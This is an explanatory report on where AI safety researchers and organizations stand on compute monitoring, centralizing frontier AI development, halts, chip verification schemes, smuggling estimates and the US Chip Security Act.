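# Where AI safety organizations stand on monitoring compute and centralizing AI development

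## What monitoring compute and centralizing development mean

In AI policy, "compute" means the specialized chips that developers use to train and run AI systems, and the calculations those chips perform. The most capable systems need enormous amounts of compute, and only a few companies can make the chips. Many people who worry about advanced AI therefore think governments could track compute to find out what developers are doing and, if necessary, restrict it to stop them.

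AI safety organizations disagree about how far to restrict AI development. Compute monitoring means tracking who holds large amounts of compute and what they use it for, while several developers keep building. Centralization means deliberately cutting the number of organizations that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to one or very few. Some people want neither as an end point and call for a halt, which would ban every developer from advancing general AI capabilities any further.

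### Why compute is governable at all

A developer makes an AI model by training it. Chips work through a very large body of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that settle how it behaves, until its output improves. Engineers call one such process a training run, and they use the word "inference" for running the finished model. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.)

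Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. According to their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, listed Grok 4 as the largest training run known by mid-2026, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, sixteen H100s would need about a thousand years for that, and a hundred thousand would need about two months. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends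 in AI*.

Developers house these chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A single AI chip draws about as much electricity as a microwave oven, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them is noticeable for its power demand as well as its size. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with around 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

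Even fewer companies supply the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that a few companies design them, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. All except Huawei now use one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of its chips in Taiwan. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the fast memory in each chip. TSMC and the memory makers depend on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

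Some parts of this supply chain serve AI almost exclusively. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took over 90 percent of the world's fast memory in 2025, and a similar share of the packaging capacity that joins memory to processor. They took only about 12 percent of advanced processor production, because the same factories also make chips for phones and personal computers. Memory and packaging are therefore good places for an inspector to start counting new AI chips.

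Data and algorithms can't be controlled the way compute can, because anyone who has a copy can make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the main academic paper arguing for governing AI through compute, bases its case on four properties: outsiders can detect large-scale compute, suppliers can deny it to a buyer, regulators can measure it, and few firms produce it.

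Governments already use this leverage, mainly through export controls, which require firms to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad or to certain buyers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and later that year it loosened them in part. The aim is to limit a rival's compute. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that favors keeping the controls, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

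*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, argues that compute governance began among people worried about AI alignment and misuse in general, then narrowed into a campaign against one country, blocking the cooperation with China that safety would need. Export controls differ from both monitoring and centralization. They limit who can buy chips abroad but leave any number of American companies free to train whatever they like at home.

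The chokepoint also has gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Huawei's chips, which come from a separate manufacturing chain, made up about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025, and a regime that monitored only TSMC and its suppliers would miss them. However, Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output in 2028 would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, even with smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply.

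### Three meanings of "centralization"

Much of the argument over compute is confused because people use one word for three different things. An invented country, Arvenia, can illustrate the differences. Six companies there build frontier AI, keep their chips in forty data centers, and don't need anyone's permission for anything.

Parliament could merge the six into one company. This would be centralization as defined above, because only one developer would remain. Its chips would still be in forty places, and nobody outside the company could stop a training run.

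Parliament could instead leave the six companies separate but order them to move their chips into three inspected sites, an approach called chip consolidation. Inspectors would know where every chip is and what it is doing, but they would have no power to refuse anything, and the companies would still compete with each other.

Arvenia could instead set up an office that must approve any large training run before a company starts it. This office would be a central authority, meaning a body that can approve or forbid AI development but does none itself. The country's six companies and forty data centers would continue to operate.

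The AI industry already shows that having few computing sites need not mean having few developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor xAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to uses such as recommendation systems and smaller models. An order to consolidate chips would therefore affect a great many firms that have no frontier model.

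Writers use the word in all three senses. Scher and colleagues at MIRI use "chip centralization" to mean gathering chips in monitored facilities, where private owners would keep them. A few pages earlier, they use the same verb for giving a handful of functions to a single technical body. By contrast, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concerns one project under the direct control of the US government. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across all cognitive domains.) *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, also uses the word for the number of developers, and treats regulating several companies as an alternative to centralizing. Someone could consistently accept the centralization that Scher and colleagues describe and reject the kind Forethought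 discusses.

### Three questions for every proposal

Labels are a poor guide, then, and it helps to put the same questions to each plan:

- How many organizations may still build frontier AI?
- Who owns them?
- Who can say no?

The main options come out like this.

| Option | How many may build | Who owns them | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Any number | Mostly private companies | Nobody; the authority only learns what developers do |
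| Licensing | Any number that qualify | No change | The licensing body |
| Pacing | Several, at a controlled speed | No change | Whoever sets the speed |
| Halt | None | Nobody, since no builders remain | The parties that enforce the ban; nobody can say yes until they lift it |
| Single project | One | A government, a group of governments or a company | Those who govern the project, and any outside body with a veto |

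Actual proposals often combine rows. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines reporting with a central authority, a new international agency that builds no AI and is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Holders of large amounts of AI hardware report their computation to this agency and to a national one. The international agency then agrees on computation limits with its member states, which give the limits the force of law.

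Pacing and a halt are easy to confuse because both may use a cap on training compute, but a cap alone only slows progress. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms would keep improving models even under a cap set below today's usual training runs. Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap could, after two years, match one that would have needed nine times as much compute when the cap was set. To stop progress, governments would also have to restrict research, which is why Scher and colleagues propose both.

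Ownership matters most when there are only a few AI projects. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers only three possible builders of advanced AI: big technology companies, national governments, and a US-led project with allies. Its author fears that leaders could misuse a national project to undermine democracy, and judges that an allied project would be less secure against theft than a national one but more secure than a company. Either government option could involve a single project, but quite different people would be in charge of each.

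The number of AI developers can also fall sharply without any change in formal ownership, so ownership alone doesn't show how centralized development is. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that a government project that took over most of the available compute could in effect ban everyone else's frontier training without literally nationalizing any company. The companies would keep their shareholders but lose the means to compete.

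It matters whether someone outside the developer holds the veto. A licensing office can refuse a company that wants to go faster. In a single project, the people responsible for refusing may report to the leaders who want to proceed, unless the founders give the veto to someone else and the project cannot revoke it.

### Why a halt does not lead toward a single project

A halt rules out even a single, tightly held project, so the positions in the table do not form a scale of strictness. Under the first article of the MIRI draft, each state promises to prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders and not to pursue it itself. A government laboratory would therefore break the agreement just as a company would.

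Centralizing AI development in a single project would not necessarily slow it down. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be deadly whoever built it could reasonably prefer six companies under strict limits on how fast they develop AI to a single project like this.

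The two ideas meet in the question of how a halt might end. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting restrictions may include a cautious, globally monitored development project, alongside proven methods for making superintelligence safe. Finke examines the project as a condition, assuming that everyone outside it would remain under the old limits. Finke finds that states could easily tell whether such a project existed, but that its existence would address the risks only indirectly and has little precedent. A successful project might also become powerful relative to any single member state, so governments may never want to create it. Finke's own recommendation does not include such a project, and would keep restrictions in place for five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them. A halt could therefore be followed by development in one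 project, development by many builders, or a longer halt, and we can infer little about which of these a person would choose from their support for the halt.

### Whose positions count

There is no official list of AI safety organizations. The term can reasonably include academics who study how to govern compute and research nonprofits that work mainly on catastrophic risks from AI, such as MIRI, Forethought and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It can also include specialists at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two US policy institutes with much wider interests. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are harder to classify. They employ many safety researchers and publish safety policies, but they also build the systems in question and would gain or lose money under every option in the table. Excluding them would leave out some of the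 most influential voices, so it makes more sense to include them and keep their financial interest in mind.

Any of these organizations can endorse positions that differ from the views of its staff. RAND and CNAS publish reports under their authors' names, so a recommendation in one of these reports is evidence of what its authors favor but does not commit the institute or their colleagues.

In 2024, Forethought published a note that tentatively argued against a single Western project because of the danger of concentrated power. In January 2026, it published *The International AGI Project Series*, papers on how desirable an international project would be and what the best version might look like. Forethought described the series as work in progress from a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue. Someone who read only one of these publications could misleadingly report that Forethought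 opposes centralization or that it is designing a centralized project.

With companies, the problem is usually that the chief executive's views are taken for the company's position. The Cairo Review essay bases its account of Anthropic on a late 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive; remarks by co-founder Jack Clark at a forum in May 2025; and the company's March 2025 submission to the White House science office, which called for strict export controls on AI chips. Only the submission is a formal request by Anthropic to a government. Amodei's essay is good evidence of what he believes, and perhaps of where the company is heading, but Anthropic can lobby for less than he calls for, or for something else.

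## Academic researchers who favor overseeing many developers

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has nineteen authors, and the word "academic" describes them only loosely. The lead authors included Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, and Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Four other authors also worked at OpenAI.

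The group wrote that its members "vary significantly in their views" of which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable, but they all claimed that a government can oversee AI development more easily through chips than through data, algorithms or people. A month later, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) made the same claim to a legal and policy audience in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*.

### What a government could do with compute

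Chips are easier to regulate than the other things AI developers need. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to an encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. Skilled researchers are scarce, but talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control it. A chip has a known speed, and only one user can occupy it at a time. Sastry and colleagues also estimate that AI chips for data centers made up less than one percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. A regulator could therefore monitor all AI chips for data centers without monitoring nearly all of the world's other computing.

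Sastry and colleagues want governments to oversee the development of AI models as well as their use. They think that restricting harmful uses once a product exists, as most regulators do, would be too late for the most dangerous models. Running a single copy takes few chips, so inspectors would struggle to find every copy, and someone who had stolen a model would not report it. A model could also cause harm inside the company that built it, before any customer had access. The researchers group the ways compute could help governments under visibility, allocation and enforcement.

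Visibility means knowing who is building what. Sastry and colleagues' main example is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It told companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, report large computing clusters and share the results of safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that size when they wrote, though Grok 4 has since used about five times that much compute. They calculated that renting enough compute to reach the threshold would cost at least $100 million, so the rule would not affect any university lab. Visibility could also calm rivals. During the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure to build more missiles, and they worry that large, unexplained investments in chips could have a similar effect.

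Allocation means steering compute toward some projects and away from others. Governments already do this when they give academics time on public supercomputers. A much more drastic option is a "compute reserve," in which one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and then decide how quickly to release them. The reserve might review the evidence every six months. If AI seemed to be advancing too fast for society to adapt, the reserve could fill only half of each customer's order and withhold the rest until the next review. In the meantime, it could rent out the withheld chips for less risky work. The authors point out that the chips would lose value in storage, that prices would probably rise, and that societies rarely trust policymakers to set the pace of a whole technical field.

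Enforcement means stopping or punishing people who break the rules. For example, a cloud company could demand audit results before hosting a large deployment, and cut off the developer if it found a violation. Sastry and colleagues would have a regulator set the conditions, because cloud companies make money by accepting customers. They also discuss building limits into chips, an idea they call highly speculative. In one version, chips would begin a very large training run only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. This would prevent anyone from starting such a run alone, but it would also give great power to each party with a veto.

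### How inspectors could check a training run

Knowing where chips are tells a regulator little about what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to find out. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The goal is to give governments high confidence that nobody has used a large number of AI chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules, while developers keep their models, data and settings confidential. It works roughly like this:

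1. Governments track the chip supply chain and keep a directory of who owns AI chips, so that nobody can quietly collect a large number of them.
2. While a chip is training a model, its firmware, the low-level software built into it, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights (its parameters).
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each large training run, with enough detail to show how the weights came about.
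4. Inspectors choose chips at random from the directory and retrieve their snapshots.
5. The developer matches each snapshot to a transcript. Inspectors test whether the training it describes would really have produced those weights.
6. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors check whether the run followed the rules. If a snapshot fits no transcript, they have evidence of an undeclared run.

Random sampling makes this practical. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip involved has kept a snapshot, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one from that run. If the company uses only ten chips, inspectors would need to examine about 26,000 for the same chance. The scheme is therefore much better at catching large runs than small ones, which suits Shavit's purpose, since the design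 deliberately excludes consumer devices.

The weak points in Shavit's scheme are the firmware, which a developer might tamper with to stop it from saving snapshots, and the transcript, which a developer might forge to pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. The scheme needs a new variant of "proof of learning," computer scientists' term for the problem of proving that a given training process produced a given model. In 2023 this was a research agenda that broke the overall problem into narrower ones for engineers to work on separately, and an inspectorate could not have adopted it the following year.

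### What the authors say against their own tool

Sastry and colleagues devote a chapter to the ways compute governance could go wrong. They warn that careless monitoring of what people run on their chips would be "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. A regulator that gathered information from every frontier developer would know more about the state of AI than any single company, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Officials could also leak secrets if they left to work for a company whose competitors they had overseen.

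They also expect economic costs. Digital industries have grown quickly in part because people could start projects without asking permission, and checks on large customers would slow some of them down. As training runs grow, a threshold that at first covers only a few companies could eventually cover much of the industry.

These researchers openly acknowledge that their proposals could centralize power. Control over computing was fairly widely distributed when they wrote, despite the few firms in the chip supply chain, and giving governments more authority over large clusters would concentrate it. Companies might capture the regulator and use it against competitors. A chip registry could be as useful to a corrupt or oppressive government as to a careful one, and governments might use their added authority to suppress dissent or entrench existing inequalities.

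Other problems could keep the tool from working at all. Steady gains in efficiency let developers reach a given capability with less compute each year, and some dangerous models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to the facilities that enrich uranium, but they concede that the analogy fails for published weights. Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need the compute it took to train the model, whereas someone who knows how a bomb works still needs the uranium.

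They propose five guardrails:

- Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI.
- Use technology that reveals as little as possible, ideally only whether a computation followed the rules.
- Control compute in advance only where the harm would be too great to put right afterward.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write legal safeguards into the system, such as judicial review, whistleblower protection, public reporting and limits on what regulators may demand.

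The first four narrow the scope of regulation, and they answer the privacy and cost objections fairly well. Only the last restrains the regulator itself, and it depends on courts and legislatures that a government intent on abuse would try to weaken. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of how feasible the hardware proposals are, offers a less hopeful assessment. It describes the conflicts with privacy and national sovereignty as structural, meaning that better engineering alone cannot resolve them.

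### A joint project as one item on a list

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists a joint international "megaproject" as the last of four ways to use allocation. People often call the idea a "CERN for AI," after the physics laboratory that European states fund together. It could mean a single organization training frontier models, shared computers for any large research project, or a laboratory working only on safety or on public goods such as clean energy. Only the first version would resemble the single project that supporters of centralization have in mind, and governments would still have to stop everyone else from building frontier models for it to be the only one.

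The authors make a serious case for a single multinational project. A frontier model costs more than most universities and some countries can afford. Private companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions that could affect all of humanity, and a project with democratic members from every region would have more legitimacy. If each extra developer brings large fixed costs for safety and security, securing one organization may be more efficient than securing many. The project could also pause before its next stage if a member state raised serious concerns. Rival states could build trust by increasing their contributions step by step, and the more each state contributed, the less likely it would be to have a secret project of similar size.

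They then argue the other side more briefly. Such a project could be "one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations" in history. In the worst case, it would help an oppressive government monopolize the technology. Nobody agrees on who should run it, and they find it "far from clear" that any existing proposal has an adequate answer. In a footnote to the efficiency argument, they say they are not claiming it definitely holds, since several developers trying different approaches to safety might learn faster and share what they find. They add there that they are not suggesting governments should certainly adopt this or any other measure.

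The paper neither endorses nor rejects a joint project, the compute reserve, or the multi-party veto. Advocates of centralization can use its arguments for a joint project, but citing it as an endorsement would mislead readers, and so would quoting only its warnings.

### From one mechanism to six layers

By 2025 two of the paper's lead authors, Heim and Miles Brundage, were working on how states could verify an agreement. Heim had moved to RAND, and Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, was at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both contributed to a longer study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which drew on published research and 18 expert interviews.

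The study divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a developer did what it declared, that what it declared was allowed, that no one is using known data centers for undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. A developer can cheat by evading only one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, a developer that wanted to cheat would have a better chance by hiding a data center.

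Baker and colleagues then describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle carry out all four tasks alone.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
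| Analog sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers check that the declared work accounts for them | Unsolved technical problems, and probably separate computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Depends on how many people are in on the secret, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on whether people can lie undetected |
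| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather their own evidence | Adversarial, and hard for anyone else to check |

Using several layers helps because a trick that defeats one may not defeat the others. If three independent layers each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it one time in eight. Real layers would share some weaknesses, and Baker and colleagues call them only "largely" independent.

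Shavit's scheme depended on chips that recorded their own activity, which is only one of six layers in this design. Chipmakers including Nvidia and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary security features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. One advantage of network taps and sensors is that engineers could fit some of them to chips already in use.

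The chip registry has also become less central. In 2024 it was one of four main ways to gain visibility. Baker and colleagues say that declaring individual chips would help but is not strictly necessary, provided organizations declare their large clusters and how they use them. They also extend verification from training to large-scale inference, the running of finished models. *Beyond Training* (2026) covers inference too, and classifies ways of governing it by how feasible they would be.

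Their threshold has also changed from the fixed number of operations used in the 2023 executive order. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, so the threshold rises as chips improve. They suggest it could be far higher in practice, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. They think a fixed limit could not hold forever, and that the purpose of verification is to watch the frontier closely enough that people can prepare defenses before the newest capabilities spread.

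Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI similarly found, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), that much of the ideal technology did not yet exist. They argued that closer access, such as physical inspections of data centers, could often substitute for it.

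That agreement leaves largely open how many developers there should be, because people can work on verification without deciding which rule is best. MIRI wants a halt. Baker and colleagues list a halt to developing an unmanageably dangerous model as just one of many rules their methods could check, along with regular safety tests, public disclosure and limits on military models.

The institutes' positions are also hard to infer from the authors' work. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a post by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues on GovAI's website, summarizes the 2024 paper under a notice that such posts give the authors' views and not the organization's. The paper has a similar disclaimer covering every author's employer.

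### Does oversight mean fewer developers?

Compute governance, as these researchers describe it, doesn't require reducing the number of developers. Reporting, registries and inspections can apply to any number of companies. Some of the researchers' ideas for allocating compute would increase the number of developers, such as subsidized compute for academics and start-ups, or new data centers in poorer countries. Others would reduce it, including export controls and a joint project that absorbed much of frontier development. Licensing need not limit the number of developers, but the cost of getting a license could keep small firms out.

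The approach relies on something other than government limits to keep the number of frontier developers small. Sastry and colleagues expect that as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, only a few organizations will be able to afford to train the best ones. The government would then only have to monitor those organizations, which it could do through their chips. If cheaper methods let hundreds of organizations build frontier models on scattered hardware, oversight would become much harder, and governments would be more tempted to limit the number of developers directly.

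An international agreement fails if a country outside it hosts enough chips to break the rules, or rents them to someone who will. One option Baker and colleagues list for dealing with this is to use export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. This would concentrate hardware geographically. It could leave every existing company in business while sharply limiting where a new one could start. The countries left out would also have little say in the rules, because without chips they would have nothing to bargain with.

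## What researchers at RAND and CNAS recommend

Neither RAND nor CNAS has an official position on who should build advanced AI, so the recommendations below are their authors' own. Many of these authors start from a narrower problem than Sastry and colleagues did. The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, but smugglers bring them in anyway, and officials have few ways to detect the smuggling. These authors want chips that are easier to trace, and some want chips that stop working if the owner breaks the rules.

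### Putting export rules into the chip

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers set out the idea of chips that can enforce conditions themselves. They think export controls work badly on their own, because controls broad enough to be effective make American chipmakers less competitive, encourage supply chains that avoid the United States, and risk alienating partner countries. Later that year, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, added that the controls are hard to target well. If chips could enforce conditions, officials could restrict particular users and uses and leave other sales alone.

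The most forceful mechanism that Aarne, Fist and Withers describe is an "operating license," which resembles a software subscription:

1. Each data center chip contains a security module, a protected component that can stop the chip from running.
2. The module checks that the chip has up-to-date firmware and a valid license key.
3. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a new key at regular intervals.
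4. If the issuer learns that someone smuggled the chip, or the owner refuses a required check, it withholds the next key and the chip stops.

Their other mechanism, verification, reveals information without stopping anything. The chip's user makes a claim, such as how much computation a training run used, and a sealed-off part of the processor certifies it. Another party can then trust the claim without seeing the user's data.

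Much of this technology already exists. Apple uses on-chip security to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses it to check remotely for tampering with the chips in its data centers. However, companies rarely design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware, as a Chinese laboratory with smuggled chips would. Aarne and his co-authors therefore propose starting with a firmware update for chips going to places where diversion is likely, followed by chips that show permanent signs of tampering, and then chips that resist it. They estimate that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. Until then, governments would need inspectors and a record of who owns the chips.

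They also suggest that the Commerce Department get chipmakers to pay for the work by promising them easier access to some export markets if they build in a specified set of security features. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND explored a similar bargain in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), which considered what features might justify exempting a chip from export controls. One of their ideas, the "fixed set," would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of others chosen in advance. A foreign customer could then run models on thousands of chips but would struggle to combine them for a frontier training run.

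Congress has since moved toward tracking chips without offering that bargain. The bills now before it would require chipmakers to help trace their exports and would also bar them from selling their best products to China for at least 18 months.

### How many chips smugglers move

The case for tracking chips depends on how many are smuggled, which nobody can measure directly. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), and Tim Fist give a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. That would be about 10 percent of the training compute China acquired that year.

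Grunewald and Fist reached the number by modeling two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large volumes from manufacturers and divert a portion. They ran the model many times with different assumptions about how many such companies exist and how much they order. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, and the share of training capacity ranged from 1 to 40 percent.

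Other evidence makes the middle of that range plausible. Six news outlets independently reported large-scale smuggling. The two researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings imply a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's median of 660,000 is much higher partly because it covers every year through 2025. Both estimates indicate that smuggling is a serious problem, but neither is precise enough to show whether a new enforcement measure has reduced it by, say, a fifth.

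Location checks would reveal which chips had gone missing and who had sold them. Grunewald and Fist want the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, to make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China. Their other proposals need no new technology: sellers would notify BIS when controlled chips change hands, whistleblowers would receive money from the fines their reports lead to, and the agency's budget would rise from $191 million to $313 million. They estimate that smugglers in three reported cases probably made more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

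### How a signal's delay reveals a chip's location

Satellite positioning works poorly inside a data center and is fairly easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares the alternatives and finds that the most promising ones measure delay. A server that the regulator trusts, at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its internal secret key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the server records how long the reply took.

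No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be at most 5 milliseconds away, or 1,500 kilometers. Light in optical fiber moves at about two-thirds of its full speed, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 kilometers. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip is not there or anywhere farther north in China.

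Someone trying to cheat can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is only weak evidence that it is far away. A reply after 30 milliseconds would be consistent with a chip 3,000 kilometers away, around Shenzhen in China, but also with a chip that really is in Malaysia, on a congested network. Over fiber, every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance, so regulators would need servers fairly close to the data centers they want to check.

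The method depends on the key staying secret. If smugglers extracted it, an ordinary computer in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. An owner could also disconnect the chip from the internet, and the regulator would then know that it had stopped replying but not where it was.

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates checking where a chip is from checking who uses it and what they use it for. Even a perfect location check would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in a Malaysian data center. Verifying that a training run stays within an agreed limit requires checking what the chips are used for, which is the hard problem that Shavit's work and the six-layer design address.

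### Where the legislation stands

The Chip Security Act would turn some of these proposals into law. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. The week before the vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

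The bill is now close to passing as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to include it. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text. The defense bill would also include two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act contains the 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China and also targets remote access to chips in overseas data centers. The MATCH Act restricts sales of chipmaking equipment.

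The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require the delay method. The version the House committee approved would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, but the department could choose among several, including on-site audits and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the audits need only be "periodic." An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and the Commerce Department could meet it by ordering surprise visits.

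Chipmakers have questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, remembers Nvidia's representatives being far more confident in private. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to reporters' questions.

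Nvidia's actions since then are better evidence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that the company had deployed technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Days earlier, Nvidia had announced that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt the software. Tracking cooperative customers is therefore feasible now, but detecting smuggling depends on whether the software would work against an owner determined to fool it, which this evidence doesn't show.

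The bill also requires far less than an operating license. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a "kill switch." A chip that turned up in Shenzhen would keep running, but American officials would know it was missing and could pursue the seller.

### Keeping a lead or limiting development

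These measures could all succeed without slowing any American AI company. The Chip Security Act covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so a data center in Texas would not have to report anything. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim as slowing China's progress and giving the United States more time to advance its own AI. Janet Egan of CNAS and Lennart Heim similarly argue in *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* that outright sales reduce America's lead for little benefit.

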